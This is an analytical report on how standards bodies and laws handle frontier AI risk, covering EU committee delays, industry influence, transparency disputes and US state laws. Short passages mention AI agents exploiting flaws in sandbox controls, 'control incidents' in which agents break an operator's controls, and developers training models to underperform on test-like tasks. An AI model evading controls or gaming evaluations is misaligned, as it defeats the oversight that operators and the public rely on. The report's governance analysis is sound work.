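The most basic gap is the definition of risk. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while the medical device standard combines the probability of harm with its severity. A late product launch that couldn't hurt anybody is therefore a risk under the first definition but not the second. Most of the five frameworks leave their definition implicit.

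OpenAI is more explicit, and refers to "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds compared with a baseline. If a developer uses its rivals' released models as the baseline, each new model may add little risk while the total keeps growing. Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend that a future standard require developers to state their baseline. Such a clause would be easy to write and audit, and it would reveal a choice that outsiders can't always see.

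The second gap is that the companies mostly describe their thresholds in words, such as a scenario in which a model helps somebody cause a catastrophe. Aviation sets a numerical limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous operation by a single aircraft. The companies also rarely explain why they chose their thresholds. Anthropic explained more than most, saying it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials.

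The levels also may not be comparable across dangers. A developer might label one model "level 4" for weapons and another "level 4" for automating AI research, but nothing in the frameworks shows that the two are equally risky. A developer that treats them alike could spend too much on one danger and too little on the other.

The aviation figure is a mature criterion, but an AI committee can't simply copy it. Engineers can estimate how often aircraft parts fail from long experience. Nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted biological attacks, and attackers change tactics when a safeguard works. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) nevertheless borrows from aviation and nuclear power. It recommends that developers do much of the risk management work before the final training run, when it should be less of a burden. A committee could adopt this timing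 without agreeing on a failure rate.

The third gap is between test results and risk. The companies rely heavily on model evaluations, but they often don't explain how a score translates into the likelihood or severity of real harm, or how they combine the results of several tests. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions about dangerous viruses correctly. That result is some evidence of what the model knows, but the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what else they need and which safeguards hinder them.

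On several other points, the standards themselves need to catch up. Ziosi and colleagues found no explicit treatment of serious incident reporting in ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 or Guide 51, and risk management standards rarely include outside testing. General standards also don't usually provide for quick tests that trigger deeper ones. This approach lets a developer save its most expensive evaluations for the models most likely to need them, and Anthropic and Microsoft have both used a version of it.

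The memo is much better evidence of what the documents say than of what companies do. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may do more internally than they publish, and they didn't measure whether any framework or standard had made a model safer. Companies also revise their frameworks, so some findings may no longer hold. Several of the 23 authors, including Gealy and Holtman, work on standards themselves, so they know the texts well but may also have a favourable view of what standards can do.

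The memo's recommendations are still useful to anyone drafting a clause, because most of them don't depend on new science. A committee can require a developer to define risk, justify its thresholds, and say in advance what each result will lead to. Harder questions remain, and the same Oxford initiative followed the memo with *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* in February 2026.

### The American frontier project

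INCITS 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", is the most direct attempt so far to write a standard on frontier risk. ANSI announced it on 16 June 2026. It is meant to cover the whole cycle of managing the risks that the most advanced general-purpose systems pose to public safety and security, such as advanced cyber and biological threats.

It doesn't mention loss of control by name, although the committee's chair, Rohit Israni, spoke of "increasingly autonomous and capable systems". The examples aren't a complete list, so the project could still cover that risk. A researcher who worries mainly about loss of control would want to settle this before the committee fixes the scope.

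The Frontier Model Forum publicly supports the project. Its director, Chris Meserole, said in the announcement that the standard would keep risk management in step with the technology. He also moderated a panel on the project at ANSI's summit on 29 July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Berkeley's speaker, Deepika Raman, co-wrote the Berkeley risk profile, so at least one researcher who has written about severe AI risks has publicly taken part in the discussion, though none of this shows who will draft the text.

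The project's definition of frontier AI could matter a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* counts a general-purpose model as "frontier", for membership purposes, if it outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If the committee borrowed this definition, a model would no longer count as frontier once better models had been widely deployed for a year, even if it could still help somebody attack a power grid. The definition therefore suits a membership rule better than a safety rule, and nothing public indicates that the committee plans to use it.

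ANSI's open invitation lets outsiders take part, though INCITS's usual membership terms presumably apply. Raman's presence on the panel also suggests the organisers wanted at least one person from outside industry and government.

Progress is harder to judge. The draft agenda for the summit, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), calls INCITS 594202x a "newly approved framework". This probably means INCITS had approved the project rather than a finished framework, because six weeks earlier ANSI was still describing a framework that the group would develop. ANSI's account of the summit, *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), mentions neither a draft nor a timetable.

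The speakers discussed how capability thresholds and threat modelling could substitute for data that doesn't exist yet. Threat modelling means working out who might misuse a system, how they would do it and what they would need. They also discussed how to write clauses abstract enough to last, and how to assess a system that keeps changing after it is assessed. These are the right problems for a frontier standard to address. But a clause abstract enough to last may also be too vague to constrain anyone, the fault Ziosi and colleagues found in existing standards.

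According to the agenda, the framework also draws on risk management processes that leading developers have published. This should give the committee concrete material and make developers more willing to adopt the standard, but it could also carry over weaknesses from the companies' frameworks. If the draft adopts a company's thresholds without requiring a reason for them, it will give those thresholds more authority without improving them. A safety researcher on the committee could start by proposing that every threshold come with a written justification and an explanation of how the test result relates to the likelihood and severity of harm.

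Researchers can also influence American standards early through NIST's "zero drafts" project, in which NIST writes an initial text and invites public comment, to speed up standards and involve more people. It has released one zero draft on testing AI and another on documenting datasets and models. Before NIST released the testing draft, the Frontier Model Forum commented on its outline in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), drawing on its member companies' expertise. Independent researchers can comment too, and if they don't, the companies' comments may be the main source of frontier expertise in the text.

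### Do process standards only certify paperwork?

Critics often complain that process standards reward good records instead of safe products. AI help with cyber attacks is a good test of this complaint. Both clauses and all the figures in the example below are invented.

Suppose a standard contains this process clause: "Before release, the developer shall assess whether the model could materially help with cyber attacks, record the methods and results, and have a responsible manager decide whether the residual risk is acceptable."

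A developer tests its model on 40 exercises in breaking into a practice network, and the model succeeds in 30. The manager reads the report, decides that serious attackers could manage without the model, records this reason, and approves the release. The developer has fully complied with the standard, although most outsiders would probably want to know much more before agreeing with the manager.

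Now suppose the standard has a threshold clause instead: "The developer shall not release the model if it succeeds in more than 10% of the exercises in the agreed test set." The model succeeded in 30 of 40 exercises, or 75%, so the developer has to hold it back, or weaken its ability to carry out attacks and test it again. The advantage of an outcome requirement like this is that the decision no longer depends on the manager's opinion.

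But a developer can also comply with the threshold clause and release a dangerous model. Suppose a different model has a 5% chance of succeeding each time it attempts an exercise. With one attempt at each of the 40 exercises, it should succeed in about two, well under the limit. An attacker, however, can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With ten attempts per exercise, the model should therefore succeed in about 16 of the 40, well over the limit.

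The committee would therefore have to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, among other things. Even then, the developer could train the model to do badly on exercises that resemble the test set. The limit of 10% would also need a justification, because nobody knows how a score on practice networks relates to damage in real ones. Without one, the clause could look precise but still block a harmless model or let through a harmful one.

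Numerical limits are possible, since some developers already use them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most developers, heavily emphasize quantitative benchmarks. But a company can choose tests for its own models and change them when they stop being informative, whereas a committee needs a test that suits many companies and stays useful until the standard's next edition.

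The best reply to the complaint is that an auditor can check a process even where nobody agrees on how to measure safety. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, give two reasons why precise AI standards are hard to write. The technology is new and complex, and many of the harms, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, are not physical. The second reason applies less to frontier risk, because deaths and disabled power stations are easier to recognise as harm than an unfair hiring decision. The first applies fully, since frontier models are the newest systems and most of the harms have not happened yet.

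Some process clauses are still weak. The one above lets the manager see the results before she decides what is acceptable. A committee could write a stronger clause, such as this one, which is also invented: "Before testing, the developer shall set the result at which it will not release the model, justify that limit, and fix the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed. A person independent of the product team shall confirm that the developer applied the limit."

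This is still a process requirement, because the developer chooses the limit. If the developer sets it at 10% over ten attempts and the model scores 40%, the developer can't release the model under its own rule. An auditor can compare dates to check that the limit was set before the test. The clause follows Ziosi and colleagues' advice to justify thresholds and decide in advance how to act on the results.

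A determined developer could set the limit at 90% and write a bad justification. Unless the standard defines what makes a justification adequate, the auditor may have to accept the bad one. Such process clauses are therefore much more effective against carelessness and managers who relax limits under commercial pressure than against a company that intends to release the model anyway.

Some useful clauses set no capability limit and rely little on a manager's judgement. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in National Law Review, summarises ten voluntary practices that NIST and two US security agencies published on 16 October 2026 for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. They include giving an agent only the access it needs, running it on single-use infrastructure, allowing connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway, and being able to stop it quickly. Developers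 should build these controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in them.

An auditor can test several of these practices directly, for instance by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the agent's environment. If the connection goes through, the developer fails the test, however good its records are. Another practice, that leaders should start or resume work only when they are satisfied with the risk, is much closer to the manager's clause and has the same weakness.

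The agencies also define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's controls. An agent that follows instructions an attacker hid in a web page doesn't count, because somebody did instruct it. The agencies define near misses too, and shared definitions would let companies count and compare both kinds of event, which could slowly supply some of the data that numerical limits now lack.

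This text is voluntary and didn't need a standards committee's approval. But it covers loss of control more concretely than the published descriptions of SC 42's and INCITS's projects do. A researcher on either committee could propose the network and shutdown practices as requirements without waiting for agreement on how capable a model is allowed to be.

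## Do delay and consensus weaken the result?

Even a good clause can't protect anyone until the committee publishes it, and JTC 21 has missed both delivery dates in the European Commission's requests. The need for consensus explains part of the delay, because a group can't finish a text while its members disagree about its purpose.

### How late the European standards are

JTC 21 first met in June 2021, almost two years before the Commission adopted its request on 22 May 2023. The request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025. According to Pouget and colleagues' timeline, the projects supporting the request did not all reach the drafting stage until September 2024. That left seven months for drafting, enquiry, voting and publication, and the enquiry on EN 18286 alone later took about three months.

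Missing the date had no automatic consequences, because the request stayed in effect. The amended request of June 2025 set a new date of 31 August 2025, which also passed without a finished standard. Meanwhile, the forecasts kept moving:

| When | Who | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission's request | 30 April 2025 |
| August 2024 | JTC 21's chair | End of 2025 |
| November 2024 | JTC 21's chair | Late 2025 or early 2026 |
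| April 2025 | CEN-CENELEC | Much of 2025, and part of 2026 for some texts |
| May 2025 | Press reports of an internal timeline | Most standards shortly after 2 August 2026; full coverage much later |

In the nine months from August 2024 to May 2025, the expected finish moved back by at least seven months. Even the last forecast now looks a little optimistic. EN 18286 came out in July 2026, 15 months after the original deadline. EN 18228, on risk management, should follow in March 2027, almost two years late. In November 2025, ETUC was still waiting for working drafts on datasets and on bias, which it tentatively expected that December.

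Pouget and colleagues note that the European standards organisations also struggled to deliver on time for medical devices and radio equipment, even when they started early. But one cause of the delay in AI standards was specific to AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, an investigation from January 2025, describes a "big push" by large technology companies to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the European quality management standard. Other experts objected that the ISO standard dealt with risks to the organisation, while the AI Act deals with risks to people. The group eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

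Some people interviewed for the investigation suspected that companies caused such delays on purpose, to keep the work at international level. They may be right, but the investigation contains no direct evidence of intent, and a sincere disagreement would also have taken time. The year's delay also had a benefit, since a group that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged would have finished sooner but with a text that the Commission considered unsuitable.

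The delay did the most serious harm by helping to postpone the law. In May 2025, MLex reported that the Commission was considering whether to "stop the clock" on parts of the AI Act, partly because the standards would be late. ETUC reported that the Commission presented its digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU rules, on 19 November 2025. The Omnibus for AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. A company that dislikes these duties can therefore benefit from a slow committee even if the committee rejects all its arguments.

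The new dates give providers more time to prepare. Pouget and colleagues suggest that standards should ideally be available about a year before the duties apply. EN 18286 meets that target with months to spare. If EN 18228 appears on schedule, providers will have about eight months.

### What the emergency measures changed

CEN and CENELEC reacted to the delay in autumn 2025 with small drafting groups and an option to skip the formal vote. On 30 September their technical board also postponed every proposal for new work that wasn't directly linked to the Commission's request, which matters more to anyone with a new idea. ETUC explains that the responsible working group must first finish dealing with the comments from the enquiry on the requested standards.

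This is a reasonable way to concentrate scarce experts on late drafts. But it also prevented researchers from proposing a European frontier-model standard, which the Commission hasn't requested. The group responsible for risk management didn't send its main draft to enquiry until May 2026, so a proposal there probably had to wait until late 2026 or later.

Some experts in the working groups raised concerns about the measures. ETUC doesn't say what they were, only that JTC 21's chair prepared an implementation plan that took them into account. One likely worry is that a small group of "already active experts" favours people whose employers let them work on standards full time. Another is that a working group that sees a text only for final comments can change little beyond its wording.

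Skipping the formal vote also helps only when countries already agree. On 14 October 2025, the working group unanimously agreed on the draft of EN 18286, but the national bodies still failed to approve it at enquiry. A researcher who has persuaded the working group may therefore still need allies in several mirror committees.

Slow work is also expensive for people without a large employer. Almost 41 months passed between the European Commission's first request and the date the citation of EN 18286 took effect. If a seat costs a charity about €22,400 a year, which is plausible for a researcher in Germany, following that standard for the whole period would have cost about €76,000. The Commission lists the length of the process and the cost of taking part among the main difficulties for the four recognised stakeholder organisations.

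### What changed in AI during those three years

METR measures AI progress with a "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released two months before the Commission's request, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, when EN 18228 went to enquiry, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more.

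That is at least a 270-fold increase in the time JTC 21 took to move its risk management standard from request to enquiry. The true figure could be higher, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The comparison exaggerates the problem for the standards JTC 21 is writing. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and completing a task half the time is far from reliable. A longer horizon also doesn't change much about how a hiring tool discriminates. The comparison is more relevant to frontier risk, because a model that can work on its own for many hours can attempt attacks that a model limited to a few minutes can't.

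How much this matters to a standard depends on what its clauses refer to. These five are invented, as if a committee had written them in 2023:

| Clause | Three years later |
|---|---|
| "Test the model on software tasks that take a skilled person one hour." | Much too easy. One hour was 17 times GPT-4's horizon and is at most a sixteenth of Mythos Preview's. |
| "Test the model on tasks hard enough that it fails at least half of them." | Still informative, as long as somebody can build such tasks. |
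| "Repeat the tests whenever the model gains new tools." | Still useful, whatever the model can do. |
| "Allow outside connections only to approved addresses." | Still easy to check, although a more capable agent may find more ways around it. |
| "Consider the risk of cyber attacks." | Not out of date, because it never required anything definite. |

The first clause would have looked cautious in 2023, but it fails because it fixes a number that made sense only for the models of the time. The second avoids this by tying the test to the model, but someone has to keep making harder tasks. METR specialises in this work and still reached the limit of what its tasks could measure, so a small provider is unlikely to do better.

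The third and fourth clauses seem best suited to a slow committee because they specify when a developer must act, or what barrier must be in place, without relying on a forecast of how capable models will be. They also leave a lot unspecified. A developer could meet the third clause by repeating a useless test every time it adds a tool, so that clause only works alongside requirements for test quality.

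The last clause survives only because it is vague, and committees that need everyone to agree have an incentive to write vague ones. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a French doctoral thesis, Gornet (2025) concludes that standards organisations are "playing it safe" and keeping AI standards general to avoid hard choices about values. She warns that the European text on trustworthiness, which she calls the main standard for complying with the Act, may largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements.

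Gornet updated the thesis in March 2025, before the final drafts existed, so her claims about several of them were predictions. She is also concerned mostly with fairness and fundamental rights, where people disagree about the goal itself, whereas few people disagree that helping someone attack a power grid is bad. Her explanation may still apply to frontier risk, because a committee has to decide how much risk is acceptable and who pays for the precautions.

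Her remedy is to write standards for particular sectors and uses, so that requirements can depend on the technology and context. This gives some support to a separate standard for frontier models, because a single standard covering both a spam detector used in a hospital and a model that can write malware would be hard to make precise about either.

### Holtman's argument about disagreement

If nobody can build tasks hard enough for the second clause in the table, either the developer can't comply or the committee drops the clause. Holtman expected something like the first outcome and explained why in a forum comment he wrote while sitting on JTC 21.

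Holtman was answering someone who doubted that standards could deal with powerful AI, because nobody knows how to verify that such a system is safe and experts disagree about what evidence would be enough. He replied that the experts don't have to agree. If they can't settle on an evidence-based way to verify that a system is safe enough, the standard will rule out compliance for that system, usually by implication. A provider that has to comply by law could then never sell the system in the EU or let people there use it over the internet.

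He thought extremely unpredictable systems would be the easiest cases, because the experts would soon agree that they had no way to verify them. He acknowledged that the AI Act gives providers that can't meet the standards other legal options, but he didn't think these would let anyone escape expert scrutiny entirely.

If he is right, the lack of a convincing test favours safety. The developer has to wait until somebody finds one, and safety researchers don't need to win an argument about which test is best. This would answer much of the worry that the field is too immature for standards.

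A hypothetical clause shows when Holtman's argument holds. A draft standard says, "The provider shall show by a reproducible test that the system takes no significant action outside its instructions." Everyone in the group accepts this duty, but nobody knows a test that works for AI agents. If the clause stays in the standard, the provider of an agent can't truthfully claim to meet it.

Now suppose a few experts oppose the sentence itself and keep objecting that it would exclude a whole class of products. The group deletes it to save the rest of the draft. The same provider can now follow every remaining clause and say it meets the standard without having shown anything about unauthorised actions.

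The guide by Pouget and colleagues, which Holtman helped update in 2025, allows for this second outcome, since working groups can drop disputed material. So Holtman's default protects people only if the group agrees on the requirement but then fails to agree on a method. A developer that expects to be shut out has good reason to oppose the requirement before the group agrees on it.

Leaving a topic out of a European standard does have a drawback, because the presumption of conformity doesn't cover that topic. The Commission can also find that the text falls short of its request. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that it would then reconsider writing "common specifications", official rules that can stand in for a missing or deficient standard. It had no plans to write any at that stage and was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Still, an expert who wants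 to keep a demanding clause can warn the group that officials may write their own rules if the text falls short.

That warning applies less to frontier models. The Commission hasn't requested a standard on them, so a working group can leave out loss of control without omitting anything it was asked for.

Holtman's argument is weaker still because harmonised standards are voluntary, and because companies can assess the conformity of most high-risk systems in-house, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A provider that can't meet a strict clause could therefore write its own justification, assess itself and start selling. It wouldn't have the presumption of conformity, though, and some customers may insist on the standard.

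A strict clause is therefore worth having, because it makes an unverifiable system riskier and more expensive to sell. But it doesn't ban the system, so it falls well short of "never ship", as Holtman's remark about other legal options also suggests.

### Who has to agree

A consensus rule gives power to whoever can keep objecting, so it matters who is in the room. Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people who seemed to be involved in JTC 21:

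| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The 55% figure combines corporations and consultancies. The group found most of the names by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people mentioned in other people's posts and a few from conference speaker profiles. It couldn't confirm that all of them were members. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, so the sample covers at most about 70% of the committee.

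The count may somewhat overstate the number of consultants, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act gains from mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn, while a civil servant gains little. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some types of people report their membership more often than others, but this seems doubtful.

The Commission's statements about who sits on the committees don't quite match. In its answers to the investigation, it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. By February 2026, it was citing a JTC 21 questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It still defended a central role for industry, since companies are the main users of the standards.

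The two counts may describe nearly the same committee, because many consultants could call themselves independent. If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample were counted as non-corporate, corporations would make up 38% and everyone else 62%. The dispute would then be mostly about whom consultants speak for, which outsiders can't check because consultants don't have to declare their clients publicly.

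A headcount is also a poor guide to how a discussion goes. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they all had the same line manager. A company with offices across Europe can join several national bodies, and Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees from each of Microsoft, IBM and Huawei in its sample. A convenor deciding whether an objection comes from an important part of the interests concerned could easily mistake one company's position for a view shared by several countries.

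Industry also supplied more than half the members of the French and British AI committees, and 30 of the 52 in the Netherlands. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. These committees matter a great deal because, as Marečková noticed, a few large countries sent most of the comments on the logging draft. If an argument fails in the French or British committee, support from a committee elsewhere can't easily make up for it.

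But an officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards, which is more encouraging for newcomers. Most of the industry members presumably don't draft any text. A researcher who does the reading and drafts text could be one of six people writing standards, even on a committee with a hundred listed members.

Gornet's interviews with JTC 21 experts suggest that those few writers tend to come from large companies, which can afford teams of experts. Academics and people from civil society struggle to find the time and money to take part, and are often frustrated. A lone safety researcher has to choose among drafts and overlapping meetings that a company team can divide among its members.

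Companies have an advantage before drafting starts, too. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a draft often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the discussion starts from there. Frontier developers already have such policies in their frontier safety frameworks. Safety researchers who bring only criticisms of these policies will be editing a company's text.

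Still, industry does not always get its way. Large companies backed the push to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, and it failed. The Commission agreed with the opponents' reading of the Act, which was a stronger advantage than numbers. Civil society experts also told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups, though they are not neutral judges of their own influence.

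### The Ombudsman's case

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025, and she opened an inquiry that September, according to her office's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. The complaint asked for experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents of the committee and its groups. It also asked for better representation of the public. It based these requests on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

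The Commission rejected the model used for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that the same rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a fair objection to adopting all of the expert groups' rules, but a weak one to publishing affiliations, which would let people see conflicts without excluding anyone.

In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court hadn't decided whether this also applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She praised the Commission for explaining how it monitors the work, but said important transparency issues remained, including what legal means the Commission has to demand more openness. She asked for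 a meeting on these points before 16 June.

On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent. The request doesn't bind the Commission, so what changes will depend on how it responds and how far CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, cooperate.

The inquiry was slow, with more than 16 months between the complaint and the request. In that time EN 18286, the first AI standard, went through enquiry, publication and citation. Any new openness will come too late for that standard, but it could still help with EN 18228 and the drafts that follow.

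A public list of affiliations would let safety researchers see when several objections came from one company, and let funders confirm who held a seat. Published minutes would also show which arguments succeeded, but they might make compromise harder, because an expert whose employer or supporters are reading along may not want to be seen giving way. Publishing affiliations first and the minutes after each standard comes out would avoid most of that problem.

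### Can a researcher's presence make a weak text look better?

A researcher who joins a committee may make the draft look more trustworthy without improving it. There seems to be no direct evidence on how often this happens with AI standards, but the process makes it possible, because a safety expert who objects once, loses and then stays quiet to keep good relations becomes part of the consensus behind the text.

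The confidentiality rules make this worse, because a member who opposed a clause for a year may not be allowed to say so. The public can then learn that an AI safety organisation took part, for example from its website, but not that its objections failed.

When the Ombudsman asked about balance, the Commission cited the share of experts from outside industry and named 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit among the civil society organisations that take an active part. That properly answered a question about who takes part, but a reader could easily take it as reassurance about the standards themselves. The Commission did not say whether the working groups accepted what those organisations proposed.

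The danger is probably smaller for harmonised standards than for voluntary ones. A provider will follow EN 18228 to gain the presumption of conformity, not because someone from SaferAI helped lead the project. A voluntary standard on frontier risk, such as the one the American committee is preparing, depends much more on reputation. If developers can say that independent safety researchers helped write it, governments may be slower to ask for anything stricter.

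The risk of lending credibility to a weak standard is a reason for safety researchers to decide beforehand what would count as failure, but it isn't a sufficient reason to refuse a seat, because the standard may appear without them. For a frontier standard, a researcher might choose two or three clauses without which the text would change nothing, such as a duty to set a release limit before testing.

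If the group removes those clauses, the researcher can keep objecting and ask their mirror committee to vote against the draft. Abstaining may also help. One JTC 21 expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that a delegate can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object.

An organisation can protect its independence by keeping some of its staff off the committee. A colleague who has never seen the confidential drafts can read the public enquiry version and publish a critical review. The review would have to rely on that text alone, and the organisation should tell its nominating body about the arrangement early. The member on the committee may find the meetings less friendly afterwards. But outsiders could then read the organisation's opinion of the text instead of inferring it from the member's name on the committee list.

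## How far do finished standards shape law and audits?

Published standards are most strongly linked to law in the EU, but that link doesn't yet extend to frontier models. Three American states regulate frontier developers directly but let them decide which standards to follow.

| Route | What gives the text force | Evidence | Reach over frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation under the AI Act | Presumption of conformity | Strong: the Commission has cited EN 18286 | None until the Commission requests a standard on them |
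| EU common specifications | The same presumption, plus a duty to justify any alternative | Clear legal power, apparently unused | None until the Commission requests a standard on them |
| California and New York laws | Penalties for breaking one's own published framework | Clear wording, no well-known enforcement case | Direct, if the developer adopts the standard |
| Illinois audits | A yearly check by an independent auditor | Untested until 2028 | Direct, but apparently without a technical standard |
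| ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | Customers and contracts | Certificates exist, but their effect on safety seems unmeasured | Indirect |
| Procurement and trade rules | Governments' duty to prefer existing standards | Strong in general, thin for AI | Indirect |

### What a provider gains under Article 40

Article 40 of the AI Act gives a presumption of conformity to systems that conform with a cited standard "or parts thereof", as quoted in INNOQ's *Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. A provider can therefore follow only part of a standard and claim the presumption for the legal requirements that part covers.

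The European Commission says each cited standard has an annex that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements. An expert who gets a clause adopted should also check that the annex links it to a requirement. If it doesn't, a provider can probably skip the clause without losing any legal protection.

Under Annex IV of the Act, a provider that doesn't follow the standard must describe in detail, in its technical documentation, how it met the requirements instead. For some biometric systems, Article 43 also lets a provider assess its own system only if it fully applies the cited standards. Otherwise, it must bring in an outside assessor.

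Standards can also affect who carries out assessments. Under the European Commission's *Article 32*, an assessment body that meets the relevant cited standards is presumed to satisfy the Act's requirements for such bodies. A researcher who cares about auditors' competence could work on those standards instead of the ones for developers.

Article 55 lets developers of the most capable general-purpose models rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard appears. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. A European frontier standard would therefore take over at least part of the Code of Practice's role, which could increase risk if the standard were weaker. The Code's safety chapter is already fairly detailed, so a vague standard might give developers an easier way to comply than they have today. Researchers who call for a European frontier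 standard should first consider whether a consensus committee would produce one as strong as the Code.

### What the Commission can refuse or replace

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't meet its request or the law. It doesn't seem to have publicly refused a finished AI standard so far, but its objections to ISO/IEC 42001 had a similar effect. Refusal also creates a problem for the Commission, because providers would have no presumption of conformity to rely on, and the EU has already postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were late.

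The Commission can also write common specifications, which give the same presumption. The European Commission's *Article 41* sets out two conditions, and both must hold. The first is that the Commission has requested a standard and one of these things has happened:

- No European standards organisation accepted the request.
- The standard missed its deadline.
- It doesn't deal sufficiently with fundamental rights.
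- It doesn't comply with the request.

The second is that the Commission hasn't cited a standard covering the same requirements and doesn't expect to within a reasonable period.

JTC 21 missed its August 2025 deadline, which seems to satisfy the first condition for the late standards. The second is harder to meet because EN 18228 is due in March 2027, so the Commission could reasonably say that it expects a citation. Under a recital of the Act (available from Springlex), the Commission should also consider whether technical complexity caused the delay before it turns to common specifications. AI standards are complex, so a late committee has a fairly good excuse.

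Article 41 can't yet be used for frontier models, because its first condition requires a request from the Commission, and there hasn't been one. Whether researchers want a harmonised standard or official rules as a fallback, they first need to get the Commission to make that request.

The list of grounds includes fundamental rights but not public safety. The Commission could therefore act on that ground alone if a standard said too little about discrimination, but if it said too little about cyber attacks, the Commission would have to show that the text didn't comply with the request. The wording of a request on frontier models would matter a great deal for this reason, and a researcher could usefully ask for it to mention specific dangers.

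Common specifications put more pressure on providers than standards do, because a provider that departs from a specification must "duly justify" that its own solution is at least equivalent. But once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it has to repeal the overlapping specification, so it can't keep a strict specification in force alongside a weaker standard. Its main protection against a weak standard is therefore to refuse to cite it.

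### How the Commission steers the drafting

In *European standardization in flux* (2026), Hennessy and Mügge studied how the Commission keeps control over work it has handed to private bodies. They examined more than 50 documents and held ten off-the-record interviews, and found methods ranging from legal powers and funding to persuasion in meetings.

A 2022 amendment to EU law made national committees more important by allowing only representatives of national standards bodies to take decisions on standards that the Commission requests. The Commission had worried that some multinationals held more votes than the bodies representing everyone else, above all at ETSI, the European organisation for telecommunications standards. Companies can still send experts to draft the text, but they need the support of national bodies when those bodies vote. A researcher on a national body's mirror committee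 therefore has a part in these decisions.

The Commission has also been more directly involved in AI standards than usual. It normally has independent consultants assess whether a standard fits the law, but for AI its own officials do this. Two JTC 21 experts told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had intervened in both JTC 21 and SC 42 when drafts conflicted with the Act. The researchers treat this account cautiously because they couldn't confirm it, and they don't count it among the methods they observed.

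If the experts are right, a safety researcher gains more from a good legal argument than from a large group of allies. A Commission official who agrees that the Act requires a clause can say so in the meeting, where everyone knows that the Commission will later decide whether to cite the standard. One Commission policymaker said in an interview that knowledge and substance win arguments in standard-setting, rather than political pressure. Policymakers have reason to describe their own work this way, but the failed push for ISO/IEC 42001 fits that description.

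This influence has limits. The Commission can't supervise the daily work of international committees, and it can't take away ISO's authority, which doesn't come from the EU. Heavy steering may also damage trust. National bodies, including the American one, raised concerns when CEN and CENELEC moved six delayed AI drafts to a small group in October 2025. Hennessy and Mügge consider that step unprecedented, though they don't show that the Commission pushed for it. If countries think that officials decide everything in the end, fewer good experts may volunteer.

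### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. These developers are companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which are close to what safety researchers mean by frontier risk. Examples include a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

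The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. The first is incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". So the law requires developers to address standards, but not to follow any. A developer could apparently comply by writing that it had reviewed the available standards and found none suitable for its models.

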